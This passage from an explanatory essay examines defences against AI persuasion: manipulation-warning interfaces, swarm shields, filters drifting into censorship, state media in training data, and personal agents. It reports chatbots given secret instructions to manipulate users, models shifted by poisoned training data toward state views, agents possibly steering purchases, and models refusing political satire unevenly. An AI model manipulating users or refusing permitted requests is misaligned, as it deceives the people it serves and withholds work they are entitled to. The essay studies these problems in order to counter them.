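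Everyday chatbots probably manipulate less often than this one, so a larger share of warnings would be false alarms. If only one reply in 28 were manipulative, the same error rates would produce about seven false alarms for every correct alert. People would soon learn to ignore the warnings or, worse, to distrust good advice. The percentages above cover only the steered recommendations, so they don't measure whether people also became warier of sound ones.

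Detection was easier in this experiment than it would be in real life. The researchers told the chatbot to describe its favoured hotel in two or three sentences and the other in one, and told the detector to look for that kind of imbalance. An operator who wanted to avoid detection would choose a pattern that the detector's makers had not described.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes a more detailed interface, called DISARM, and reports a larger effect. In the experiment, 488 people asked a chatbot for advice on a subject such as managing their money. The chatbot had secret instructions to lead them towards a harmful belief, for example by encouraging high-risk financial decisions. After the third reply, 238 of them saw a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative, and a short tutorial explained the interface's tools.

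DISARM tagged each manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users who clicked the tag saw the manipulative phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. A summary modelled on a nutrition label showed the share of replies that used at least one tactic.

People moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the harmful belief without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a 78% reduction. People with DISARM also trusted the chatbot's intentions less, averaging 3.5 out of 7 compared with 5.0. Yet about 40% of their messages offered no resistance and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives, so people can apparently discount advice without arguing about it.

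However, DISARM only displayed the tactic and hidden aim that the chatbot had recorded before writing each reply, and did not detect manipulation itself. When the researchers had a language model identify the tactics from the text alone, it agreed with two human coders barely more often than chance. The two humans agreed only moderately with each other, which suggests that subtle manipulation is hard even for people to identify from text.

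DISARM therefore resembles a very thorough disclosure of intent, and it also depends on the operator's cooperation. Because every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative, the results don't show how DISARM would affect trust in honest advice.

The researchers also raise the possibility of a "protective honeypot", in which warnings make people feel safe enough to continue a conversation they ought to leave. They recommend that interfaces offer a way out, such as switching to another chatbot or a human source.

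### Shields against swarms

Schroeder and colleagues propose a similar defence for social media. Platforms would offer "AI shields" that run on the user's side and help people deal with posts that probably come from a swarm. Readers would decide whether and how to use them. A propaganda researcher could leave the shield off, and someone exhausted by fake arguments could hide everything suspicious.

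A shield on one person's phone may encounter only two or three of a swarm's thousand accounts, too few to compare. It would need scores from the platform, which can compare all accounts, or from other users who agreed to pool what they had seen. Relying on the platform's scores would leave much of the power with the platform, and pooling would reveal what people read.

A shield's mistakes would do less damage than mistaken takedowns. If the shield wrongly identifies a campaigner as part of a swarm, the campaigner keeps the account and can still reach everyone who does not use the shield. But if almost everyone uses the same shield, the mistake would cut the campaigner off from nearly as many people as a takedown would.

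### When a protector becomes a censor

Suppose a city's tap water is contaminated, and a filter hides a resident's accurate post about it because the post looks like scaremongering. If 1% of readers have installed the filter, the resident loses 1% of the audience. If the platform turns the same filter on for everyone and 95% never change the setting, the resident loses 95%. The filter makes the same mistake in both cases, but in the second the platform made the choice for most readers.

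A default filter like this restricts speech, and it becomes censorship if it hides posts because of their content and people cannot easily avoid it. An off switch doesn't prevent this if people don't know the filter is on, or if turning it off also brings back all the spam and abuse. A platform could reduce the problem by asking each user to choose whether to use the filter when they join, with neither option preselected.

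A company can also change its assistant after people have chosen it. Someone may install a filter because it hides fake accounts, and a later update may make it hide "misleading" opinions too, which the user did not agree to when installing it.

The danger is greatest when a government both requires everyone to have a filter and decides what it hides. A ministry could describe criticism of its war as emotional manipulation and order phone makers to demote it. A quiet request to the few companies whose assistants most people use might have the same effect. No post would be deleted and no account closed, so this censorship would be harder to prove than a takedown.

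### How governments already influence chatbots

Governments may affect what assistants do without asking anyone to change them. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) examined this in ten language models from six companies. The board is a quasi-independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. In March 2026 its researchers asked the models to write protest flyers and satirical poems criticising leaders and governments. The requests were in English and came from an Australian internet address.

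The models refused 14% of requests about Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They refused 34% of requests about Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, which actively enforce laws against criticising those in power. Restrictions meant for people in Thailand could thus limit what an Australian can write about the Thai king.

The models differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% of requests about the permissive places and 59% of those about the restrictive ones, while Llama 4 Maverick refused 0% and 30%. The gap is not inevitable, since GPT-5.2 refused nearly the same share of both (23% and 24%), and Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused nothing. Companies have replaced several of these models since the test, and the results may not apply to their successors.

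Some models explained a refusal by citing a general policy against criticising named leaders, then criticised Donald Trump or King Charles III when asked. The board could not establish the cause, which might be training data, deliberate restrictions or caution about the user's safety. It wants companies to tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has affected an answer, and to name the country involved.

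The test covered what models would write, not how they would rank other people's posts. But filters and warning tools often use the same models. If a model treats criticism of the Saudi crown prince as too risky to write, a filter built on it might also demote a Saudi exile's posts without the exile or the readers knowing.

Training data is one possible explanation for such patterns. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) found that 3.1 million Chinese documents in one large public training collection, or 1.64% of its Chinese documents, matched media coordinated by the Chinese state. The share reached 24% among the Chinese documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions.

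To test the effect, the researchers gave an open model extra training on this material. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Answers from commercial models fit this pattern. When nine people compared answers about China without knowing the purpose, they rated the Chinese-language answer as more favourable than the English one in 75.3% of comparisons.

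Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* describes a later test of GPT-5.5 covering 38 countries. The less free a country's media, the more the answers in its own language favoured those in power. Tang (2026) reports in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* that Waight's team found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots, though the team expects them to try. A notice about government pressure would not reveal this kind of bias, because the company may not know about it.

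Official attempts to remove bias carry their own risk. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement about AI companies that secretly train models to produce "ideologically motivated distortions" in factual answers. Hidden distortion would harm users, but officials enforcing the policy would have to decide which answers are distorted, and they have political interests too. The Future of Free Speech, the think tank that published Calvet-Bademunt's article on governments and chatbots, told the Commission that the policy would violate the First Amendment.

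Assistants can also mislead people by mistake. Calvet-Bademunt reports that about one in five American voters had asked a chatbot about elections and politics before the November 2026 midterms. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. In a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, 14% of the October answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got similar results on the web.

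An assistant that made such mistakes while checking posts could mark an election office's correct deadline as false. Voters who trusted it more than the office might then miss the deadline.

### Agents that read on someone's behalf

Personal agents raise the stakes because they act for people as well as answering their questions. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects, and Meta offers a competing agent called Muse. In October 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half.

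An AI assistant that filters its user's feed could be a strong defence against AI influence. It could read a campaign's messages, check the claims, find out who paid for them and pass on only what the user wants to know. This would make it hard for a swarm of AI accounts to wear the user down, because the user would never see their posts.

A summary conceals more than a reordered feed does, because people can still scroll down to a demoted post but have no obvious way to find what an assistant left out when it turned fifty articles into five sentences. The assistant also has information about its user's habits, worries and plans, and can raise a subject at any time. These features would make it an unusually effective way for a company to persuade people.

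The company's interests may also conflict with the user's. Meta sells advertising on Facebook and Instagram, so it might lose money if Muse effectively protected people from the content that keeps them there. The e-book experiment showed that a chatbot can steer shoppers without most of them noticing, and an agent that makes the purchase itself may not need to persuade anyone. A minimum safeguard would be to require agents to disclose any payment or instruction that affects what they recommend or leave out.

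### Keeping control of a filter

Publishing a filter's rules lets outsiders object to particular choices, such as the eight attitudes, the four-point threshold and the formula for moving posts that Piccardi and colleagues listed. But outsiders can't tell from the rules alone how a language model will apply them. To test this, an auditor could take a thousand posts, swap the names of the two parties and compare the scores. If "Republicans are ruining this country" gets five points and the same sentence about Democrats gets three, the filter is biased, even if its rules look fair. Publishing the rules also helps manipulators, who can reword a post until it scores below the threshold.

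Running the filter on the user's own device would keep its provider from reading everything the user reads. In a survey that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, 82% of people rated their chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. AI Watchdog uses a model that anyone can download, so it could in principle run on the user's device, though the researchers ran it on a server. The model has 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and even compressed to four bits each they would take up 35 gigabytes of memory, more than most laptops have. Smaller models may soon work just as well, but running a model locally doesn't remove any bias it picked up in training.

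Competition between providers would let people leave a filter they no longer trust. One person could use a filter from a civil liberties group and another could use one from a church or a newspaper. Platforms would have to let these outside filters in. Both feed experiments worked only in desktop browsers, which shows how little an outsider can change without the platform's help. An American law that forced platforms to cooperate could face a First Amendment challenge, since the Supreme Court treats arranging a feed as the platform's own expression. Outside filters would also have access to posts by a user's friends, who never agreed to that.

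Users could also have less choice than the number of filters suggests. If twenty filters all use the same two or three language models, they may share the same blind spots, so real competition would require different models as well as different brands. The Oversight Board raises the same concern about every product built on a few large models, because a restriction in a model can spread to all the products that use it.

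A visible list of hidden posts would let people catch mistakes, but few would read it. In early trials of DISARM, people rarely used a detailed panel that stayed open beside the conversation, because they found it overwhelming. A small random sample would be easier to check. Piccardi's filter moved down a median of 22 posts a day, or about 150 a week. If a fifth of those were mistakes, someone who checked ten of the week's demoted posts at random would have an 89% chance of finding at least one mistake. The filter could show ten posts each week and let the user mark any it was wrong to demote. This would not help much with posts that look false but are true, since the user would have to investigate each one.

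People should also be able to switch a filter off in one step and take their settings elsewhere, but this protects them only if they can do so safely. Under a government that expects citizens to keep its filter on, a record of who switched it off would be dangerous, as asking the US Post Office to deliver communist mail was in the 1960s. An off switch that works entirely on the user's device would leave no such record, but a government that controls the device could remove the switch.

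### Filters that people choose for themselves

Even a filter that its user fully controls may be harmful, because people might use it to avoid everything they disagree with. A voter could hide all criticism of a favourite candidate and call it protection from manipulation. If millions did the same, citizens would know less about one another's views, and honest critics could lose their audience without being censored.

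The evidence that narrow feeds make people more hostile is mixed. Stray and colleagues note that political attitudes did not detectably change when researchers working with Meta showed Facebook users fewer posts from like-minded sources. Piccardi and colleagues cite one experiment in which polarisation fell when people saw more from the other side, and another in which it rose. But these experiments tested limited changes to people's feeds, not the effect of years behind a filter designed to remove all opposing views.

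Filtering a feed may reduce what people know more readily than it changes how tolerant they are, as happened when Facebook removed reshared posts from some users' feeds. A filter that hides angry posts could also leave people less informed, since people are often angry about real injustices. Someone who hides every angry post about police violence may enjoy their feed more but never learn that the violence happened.

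Filters can add material as well as remove it. The Add News method, which added posts from a range of news sources, reduced polarisation about as much as the method that moved insults down. But it was also one of two methods that made users' experience worse. The other, Challenging Stereotypes, also showed people posts they would not normally have seen. Stray and colleagues suggest that both methods may have displaced posts that users valued. Users' experience worsened by less than 0.07 standard deviations, so many people might not mind, but those who choose a filter for comfort will tend to avoid filters that broaden what they see.

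Forcing people to use a broader filter would take away the choice that makes filters compatible with free speech. Free speech has never guaranteed anyone an audience, and people have always been able to buy one newspaper and ignore the rest. A provider could instead suggest a broad mix of sources and occasionally show users which subjects or viewpoints have disappeared from their feeds, though some users would choose to keep them hidden.
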